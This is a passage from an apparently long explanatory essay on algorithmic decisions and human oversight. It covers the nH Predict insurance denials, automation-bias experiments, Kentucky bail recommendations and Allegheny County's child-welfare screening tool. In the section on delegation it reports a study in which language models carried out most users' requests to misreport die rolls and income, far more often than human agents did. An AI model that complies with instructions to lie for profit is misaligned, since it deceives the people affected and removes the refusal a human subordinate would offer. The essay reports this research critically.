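Two days before Walter's denial, a naviHealth medical director did cite the 16.6-day forecast in asserting that she no longer qualified. This was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it does not disprove UnitedHealth's account of its own plans.

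### What successful appeals can prove

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. They base this on their belief, not on published data, that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time. Even if that is right, patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so the success rate of appeals does not establish the error rate for all denials.

KFF, a health policy research group, has better figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, though they cover a different kind of decision. In prior authorization, the insurer approves or refuses treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. For every 1,000 refusals, about 93 appeals succeeded and 22 failed. Nobody appealed the other 885,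 so the share of refusals that an appeal would have overturned could be anywhere from 9 per cent to 98 per cent. The figures also cover every kind of treatment and do not separate refusals that software influenced from the rest.

The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal denials, but that figure comes from plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. The rate for Medicare Advantage plans is more than fifty times higher, though still low enough for an insurer to save money by issuing denials it could not defend.

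A patient who wins an appeal may soon be denied again. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, says UnitedHealth sent her a second denial the day before an outside body overturned the first. That body could restore her cover but, like the Australian tribunal that cancelled individual Robodebts, could not stop the practice. Kell also says that after each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision, and the company would not tell her. Van Terheyden, by contrast, had the name of the doctor in his case.

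### The records a court ordered, and the laws on reviewers

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare statute overrides them. The judge allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care each patient needed.

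The company wanted to limit the evidence it had to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to produce documents on what nH Predict was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations on these stays, and who sat on its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. This division is sensible because the code could show how the software arrived at 16.6 days, but not what happened to an employee who asked for 20. The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

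The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer adopted the company and its software together, so it is unclear which of them caused the increase. Axios (2024) reports that the committee's majority staff conducted the investigation while Democrats were scrutinising the programme.

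American law required individual assessment long before this software existed. In 1987 a judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients were entitled to a decision based on the facts of their own case, not a blanket rule. Since 2024 federal regulators have applied the same principle to Medicare Advantage insurers' software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it must base its decision on that patient's own circumstances.

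Another federal rule makes insurers publish their denial rates, starting with those for 2025. Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* lists UnitedHealth first, with 17 per cent of standard Medicare Advantage requests denied. Insurers do not have to publish the reasons for denials or separate them by type of treatment, so outsiders cannot tell from the figures what part software played.

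California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by allowing only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Software used in the process must consider the patient's own medical history and not rely solely on group data. The federal statute that blocked most of the claims against UnitedHealth probably also keeps this law from applying to Medicare Advantage.

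An insurer could meet the first requirement on paper by doing what Cigna did, since licensed doctors already signed Cigna's denials. The second would be harder to meet with a system that compares two codes. To enforce either requirement, a regulator would need to know which records the doctor opened and for how long, which a signed letter does not show.

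## Experiments on delegation, oversight and blame

A log of which records a doctor opened, and for how long, would still not show what she would have decided without the software. Experiments can provide better evidence of this, because researchers give comparable cases to people with and without a machine's help and compare what they do. Some of these experiments involve people who check a machine's advice, while others involve people who tell a machine what to do. In the second kind, automation can have a very large effect on honesty.

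### Asking a machine for profit

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Each participant privately saw ten die rolls and was paid according to the numbers reported, with one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Someone who reported honestly would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who reported a 6 every time would earn 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

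| Who reported, and how | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of sample reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

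In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates.

A person who cheats by giving the machine rules has to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is plainly an instruction to lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never mentions lying, even though the machine reaches that goal by lying. Köbis and colleagues argue that this gives people plausible deniability, even in their own eyes. A sales director who would never write "tell customers the cheaper plan has sold out" might feel comfortable setting a system to maximise revenue per call.

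Deniability does not explain all the results in the table, though. Honesty fell by 20 percentage points even when people wrote rules, which the researchers did not expect because a written rule leaves nothing to deny. They also predicted that the vaguer methods would tempt more people to delegate, but about half delegated whatever the method. People apparently did not seek out a vague instruction, but many took advantage of one when they had it. The examples and the dial also presented cheating as an ordinary option, which some participants may have taken as permission.

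These people still made a design-level choice when they set the dial, and it settled all ten reports at once. They avoided choosing openly, so an investigator who later asked what they had meant by "profit" might not learn much. But the setting itself is evidence. A dial turned all the way to profit is harder to explain away than a spoken hint, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more traces than delegating to a person.

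In a later study, 390 people gave both a human agent and a language model written instructions for the die task in ordinary language. They reported asking for some cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance more than any other safeguard tested.

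The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The human refusals matter more here, because a subordinate who refuses is a second person with a choice. An organisation that automates the job loses that person, much as Robodebt lost the compliance officers who would have telephoned Mia.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

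European law relies heavily on people to catch an AI system's errors. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested how well this works against discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, and they describe the procedure in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*:

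1. They had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, and decide how much of a profitable loan to pay back.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and ended up strongly favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both facts out.
3. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.
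4. The professionals earned money according to how one of the people they had chosen actually performed.

The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals were no more willing to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

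The discriminatory model still changed who got chosen. Without a model's advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The 477 people advised by a generic model made 5,724 choices, enough for a weak influence in one direction to show up in the results, though almost any of these people could truthfully say they had often disagreed with the software. An auditor checking how often reviewers override a system would find plenty of overrides here and might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was working.

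The professionals still seemed to exercise choice in individual cases, since their own preferences affected their decisions about as much with either model as without one. This contributed to the problem, because some of those preferences were also discriminatory. In interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

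The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals knew that nobody would lose a real job and that they would not have to justify their choices. Other experiments have found far more deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates on their own, but followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Because two hiring experiments produced results as different as 55 and 90 per cent, it makes little sense to speak of a general rate at which people defer to machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

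### Doctors who get wrong advice

Medicine has the clearest tests, because researchers can plant an error and see whether the doctor catches it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 46 per cent of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

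*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a newer trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

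Some of the 28-point gap is help that the doctors given bad advice missed, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse the bad advice made doctors than they would have been alone. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the doctors had training, time and complete freedom to ignore the AI, which is more than many reviewers get.

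Pathologists appeared to do much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with an image-reading AI rather than a language model. They estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they crossed a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The automation bias rate was therefore about 7 per cent, or 38 of the 560. However, the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or the two already agreed. The rate that matters to patients, among cases where the pathologist was initially right and the AI wrong, must be higher.

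### What helps people catch the errors

The pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably helped. Researchers at Columbia University found that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first (described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). An insurer or a welfare office could have reviewers record their own view of a case before they see the score, though this would take some extra time.

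How well people oversee an AI also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The corrections would make a useful audit trail, but requiring them makes agreeing with the AI the quickest way to finish. Organisations that require a written reason for every override should probably require one for approvals as well, at least in a sample of cases. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the choice of reviewer also matters.

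A warning about the particular case can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light with a percentage that rated each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two cues together, so either one might account for most of the improvement.

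The researchers set the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models. It made the doctors better at oversight by showing them when to be suspicious, but they then relied on a second set of machines to decide when to doubt the first. If all the models missed the same error, the light would be green and a doctor would have more reason to accept the error than without the light.

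### Bail judges and the cover of a recommendation

The people in the earlier experiments had little to fear from being wrong, unlike a bail judge, who may release a defendant who then commits a crime that makes the news. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. The algorithm was a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for factors such as earlier failures to appear in court. Officials told the judge by phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, and the judge set bail within minutes.

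In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of defendants at low or moderate risk (13 points or fewer). The calculation of the risk levels stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail ("lenient bail"). The law raised this by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Albright then compared defendants with risk scores of 13 and 14, on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below the line had already been 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". After the law,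 the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seemed to add 6.2. Some judges may not have asked about risk levels until the law required it, and allowing for this reduces the lowest estimate to 4.6. Since only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, the recommendation increased leniency in these borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

If a recommendation only informed judges about risk, it should have had almost no effect, because they could already hear the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In her model, a judge compares two expected costs and sets money bail if

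(chance of detention × cost of detaining) < (chance of misconduct × cost of having released).

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a man will reoffend or miss court, and rates the public anger if he does at 100. Releasing him then has an expected loss of 20. Money bail would keep him in jail half the time, which she rates at 30, so its expected loss is 15 and she requires it. If the legislature recommends release, she can point to the recommendation if he reoffends, and the anger she expects falls to 60. The expected loss from releasing him is then 12, so she releases him, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

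Nobody measured what the judges feared, however. Albright infers it from the pattern of their decisions and supports it with anecdotes, such as New York judges who told courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected a statute, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Her data are stronger evidence against the idea that the recommendation only conveyed information about risk than for the idea that it protected judges from blame.

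Evidence from elections makes it more plausible that people follow algorithms as cover against blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The algorithm's advice was presumably no better before elections, but ignoring it had become riskier for the judge. Voters are a forum in Bovens's sense, and these judges responded to them by deferring more, which counts against the hope that stronger accountability will make people use algorithms more thoughtfully.

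Other research suggests that Kentucky's recommendation had less effect in the long run than one might infer from Albright's numbers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges adjusted to the recommendations but later drifted back towards their earlier practice. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. These findings are compatible with Albright's, which covered a decision about money over two years, partly because some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway.

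Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Even if judges should therefore defer more, someone still has to decide how many defendants to release, because an accurate ranking does not settle that. In Kentucky, the legislature set the cut-off for lenient bail at 14 points, and about 90 per cent of cases fell below it. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' earlier practice would have been 4 points. If a judge uses the recommendation to avoid blame, the people responsible for the cut-off can still be identified, because they are elected legislators and their decision is in the statute book.

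### Whom observers blame

Following an algorithm's advice protects a decision-maker from blame only if other people accept it as an excuse. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as potential jurors, a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the system recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed the advice than one who did not. When it recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. Following AI advice therefore seems to protect doctors from blame when the advice is conventional, which may reassure cautious doctors more than patients who need something else.

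Using an algorithm may also shield companies from blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. Jurors who react the same way would be a problem for plaintiffs like Derek Mobley, even though his remaining claims against Workday do not require proof of motive.

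Other experiments point the other way. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) found that people blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same bail decision, and expected both to justify it. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and both had made mistakes, people blamed the person more. This result is much closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to the idea that automation shields people from blame.

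These studies differ in whom people could blame, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. The driver had a visible chance to prevent the accident and missed it. The doctor who followed standard advice had done what most doctors would do, and the hiring stories often included no individual to be angry with. If so, having a person review an algorithm's decisions could move blame from the company to the reviewer without improving the decisions. But this interpretation compares separate experiments, all of which asked people to react to short stories. Participants did not have to find out who was responsible, which is the difficult part for someone who has received a Robodebt letter.

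### From the experiment to the office

Deference has the most evidence, from several professions and kinds of software, but its size varies too much to apply any laboratory figure to a particular workplace. The evidence for cover includes a large effect in real courtrooms and some support from observers' judgments, though the motive is still an inference. Vague delegation has produced the largest differences, but in a game played for cents. I expect something similar among managers who set targets, but the die-roll studies cannot establish it.

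One trial in real clinics is a reason for caution about the medical results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot with notes by doctors working without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had not planted any errors, and if the chatbot mostly suggested what a competent doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had copied it.

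Organisations also differ from laboratories in ways that could make deference worse. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, while Cigna's medical directors took 1.2 seconds. No participant had a manager who counted disagreements, whereas naviHealth's case managers had theirs counted when a patient stayed longer than the forecast. Work experience can also reduce deference, because people who handle the same kind of case for years may learn where the software goes wrong and overrule it, as child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania can. The experiments gave people very little chance to learn this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right, without which even a conscientious reviewer cannot know when to trust her own judgment.

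## Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff can overrule a score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them. Their cases are real, unlike those in most of the experiments, and the first screeners to use the score had already learned the job without it. A software fault then gave them wrong scores for some calls, which let researchers test whether they followed the score even when it was wrong.

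### From a telephone call to a score

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, of Auckland University of Technology, built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for the county. The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of a call. The team trained it on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using county records such as earlier reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.

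Staff use the tool only where the law gives them a choice. The county must investigate allegations of abuse, but it may dismiss a report of truancy, a parent's drug use or most kinds of neglect. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe how staff handle such a report:

1. A teacher, relative or other caller rings the hotline. The screener writes down the allegation and looks up the family in county records.
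2. The screener runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20.
3. The screener recommends investigating the family or dismissing the call, and sends a supervisor a case report with the recommendation, the score and other details.
4. The supervisor makes the final decision. A score of 18 or more makes investigation the default, and a supervisor who wants to dismiss the call must go through an override process.
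5. If the supervisor decides to investigate, a different caseworker visits the family.

The county also records whether the investigator opened a case and whether the child went into foster care, so researchers can compare the score, the decision and the outcome. Investigators never see the score, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the hotline.

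The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would call again about the child, and displayed the higher of the two results. The county dropped that prediction from later versions because people may call repeatedly about problems well short of serious abuse.

### Wrong scores on real calls

The fault occurred in the first version of the tool, where some database queries wrongly returned a zero (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Suppose a teacher reports that eight-year-old Tyler often comes to school hungry, and neighbours have already reported his family three times. If the query returns zero earlier reports, the tool might show a score of 12 instead of 18.

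The researchers compared the score that staff had seen on each call with the score the tool should have given. The two were usually equal or close, but some errors put a family's score on the wrong side of the threshold for a mandatory investigation. The study covered calls from August 2016 to December 2017, with calls from the previous 19 months for comparison. It excluded calls without a score and calls on which staff had no choice, leaving 11,802.

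Staff clearly paid some attention to the tool, because they chose different families to investigate after it arrived. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But among calls whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory investigation, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

But they did not simply follow the score they saw:

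- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent if the score was too low and around 30 per cent otherwise.
- When a call should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated it about as often if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if the flag had appeared.
- They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with a mandatory flag, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have had one.

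The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners' judgment was good. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The county says investigators did not know the scores. If so, the scores cannot have influenced them directly.

However, a screener who ignored the score and read Tyler's file would have got his case right too. We can't tell from the study whether a screener doubted the score or had already made up her mind. Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with an inflated score about as often as families whose correct score was that high. This may be the safer mistake for a child, but it exposes some parents to an investigation they might have avoided.

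Screeners don't seem to have worked out that the software was faulty. They compensated for wrong scores on individual calls, but the tool went on producing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, though staff might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the records.

### Why a screener could catch a wrong score

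De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested several explanations, which they could not test separately. The most important is probably that screeners had information from outside the tool. They had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which would still show Tyler's three earlier reports. In the warehouse example, Dana's reviewer had only documents that depended on the same faulty scanner.

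Staff also had time to consider each case. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each, far longer than Cigna's medical directors took. Supervisors had the authority to dismiss a call with a mandatory flag, and an early study cited by the county found that they overrode about a quarter of these flags. Researchers could count the overrides because the county had recorded both the score and the decision.

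Finally, the screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. This question matters more every year, because anyone who has joined the hotline since August 2016 has always worked there with a score.

An override does not always correct an error, though. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. A reviewer who had found a real error might give the same reasons, so independent evidence, such as an investigator's visit, is needed to establish whether the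 score was wrong.

### Did staff or the tool reduce racial disparity?

Another group of researchers asked what would have happened if the county had let the first version of the tool decide alone. They originally reported that the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of 9 points when staff used the tool. The county then told them that their data misidentified some children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points.

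| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high-risk child | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison depends partly on the score threshold used. Investigating every high-risk child would have covered 58 per cent of all children, well above the share that staff investigated. But even the much stricter mandatory rule would have produced a larger racial gap than staff did. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who disregarded an old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

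The gap was almost the same before and after the tool arrived, so staff seem to have stopped the tool from widening it without narrowing it much themselves. It is also unclear whether staff were more accurate than the tool. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate in the original data, but staff were 2 points more accurate in the corrected data, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy.

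The county says the tool itself has reduced disparity. It cites a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse and two co-authors, which estimated that among the highest-risk calls the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) lists this study as independent, although the co-authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, helped to create the tool. The same document summarises an evaluation by Stanford researchers whom the county hired. They compared a later version of the tool with the period before its introduction and estimated that the gap in investigations shrank by about a third, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

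*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool, found that access to the score reduced racial disparity in investigations among low-risk children, which gives the county's view some support. These findings can all be true because the county compares staff with and without the tool, while Stapleton and colleagues compare staff who have it with the tool working alone.

### Pressure to agree with the score

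Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors when the tool was about five years old. They found that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how much staff relied on it. According to the county's own summary of the interviews, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and they thought their feedback counted for little. They did not know which facts went into the score or how much each one mattered. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to see what changed.

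A supervisor needs an override to dismiss a call with a mandatory flag but not to accept the flag, so the extra work falls mainly on supervisors who disagree. An override also leaves evidence that could embarrass the supervisor if the child later comes to harm. The records that let outsiders check human review may discourage some reviewers from disagreeing, much as Kentucky's judges may have used a recommendation to protect themselves from blame.

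The county replies that staff have used the tool prudently and that it has improved their decisions. In 2024 the county planned to train new screeners and give individual feedback on whether their overrides had made decisions better or worse. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had received no such feedback.

### Choices that staff cannot override

Human review of a call doesn't change the design choices behind the score. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined some of these choices, mostly in an update to the tool's second version. It gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. If someone reports concern about the youngest, the county labels the whole household high risk because of the teenager's score. Under this rule, 33 per cent of households with a Black member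 would have been labelled high risk, compared with 20 per cent of others.

The auditors also questioned the data. Juvenile probation records flagged 27 per cent of Black households and 9 per cent of others. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, its accuracy fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They also found people whose data differed only in whether an alleged perpetrator had a history of using public mental health or addiction services. That history raised the score by up to three points, enough to move it from 15 to 18. Families who pay for private treatment probably do not appear in these records.

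The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none. Putnam-Hornstein has since defended the use of mental health and addiction data, saying that she knows of no child-welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that leaves them out. This is a reasonable argument for considering a parent's present condition, but a weaker one for counting a fact that stays on a family's record for ever, such as a parent's time in the county jail many years ago. A screener can disregard such a fact on a particular call, but only if she knows or guesses that it has raised the score.

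### The tool in 2026

The county introduced the second version in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), and was using a third by the time of the ACLU audit. It has also changed what screeners see. As the county described the tool in April 2024, screeners see a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. They see a "low-risk protocol" label if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The software then preselects investigation or dismissal, and supervisors can override either.

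The preselected dismissal makes it harder to apply the 2020 findings to the present tool. In the first version, staff could investigate a low-scoring call without overriding anything, and they were best at correcting scores that were too low. If the fault gave Tyler a 12 today, the software would preselect dismissal, and someone would have to reverse it.

Allegheny County was still using the tool in October 2026, according to its Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, but the county's 2024 paper says the model predicts removal by a judge. These differ because a child can suffer harm without anyone noticing, and removals also depend on which families the county investigates.

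Outside oversight has come largely from evaluations and an ethics review that the county commissioned, and from researchers it gives data to. The department's new director, Alex Jutca, had been interim director for six months before his appointment (WPXI's *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named* (2026)).

### What the families can find out

Staff discretion probably spared some families an unnecessary investigation, but it gave none of them a way to see or correct their score. In autumn 2021 Lauren and Andrew Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital after she began refusing her bottles. The county took her into custody. Both parents have disabilities and wondered whether this had counted against them. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that a caseworker told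 them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

This is hard to reconcile with the county's statement that no caseworker sees the score after a decision to investigate. The caseworker may have been guessing. The county has a good reason to hide the score from investigators, who might otherwise visit a family expecting to find neglect. But as a result, the official the parents meet cannot explain the score or correct a mistake in it.

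Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score. Parents can fight a removal in court, but without the score they cannot show that the removal was based on, for example, another man's jail record. In a case about a telephone contract, the CJEU gave CK a stronger right to information than these parents have.

In late 2022, US Justice Department lawyers urged people to file formal complaints about possible bias against disabled parents, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). Frank filed one for the Hackneys and filed or helped with complaints for two other families. She says the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment and had apparently announced no findings by autumn 2026. At the end of 2023, two years after the county took their daughter,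 the Hackneys were still waiting for her to come home.

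## Canada's visa sorting, under rules that require records and human review

Since 2019, Canada's federal rules have given people more information about automated decisions than Allegheny County gives parents. Departments must publish an assessment of each system and explain its results, and for the riskiest systems a person must make the final decision. The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), applies these rules to software that sorts visitor visa applications. Critics of automation have long asked for most of these safeguards, so the visa system is a good place to see how much applicants gain from them.

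### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the directive. It covers software that makes or helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it covers simple rules as well as artificial intelligence. One of the guide's examples is sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria.

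The directive exempts software that only automates calculations or applies a clear rule from legislation. It also leaves out the tax agency, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly. The exemption for calculations could cause trouble in a case like Robodebt. Robodebt's central step was a division, so officials who insisted that averaging was lawful might have claimed the exemption, even though the averaging replaced a compliance officer's inquiry.

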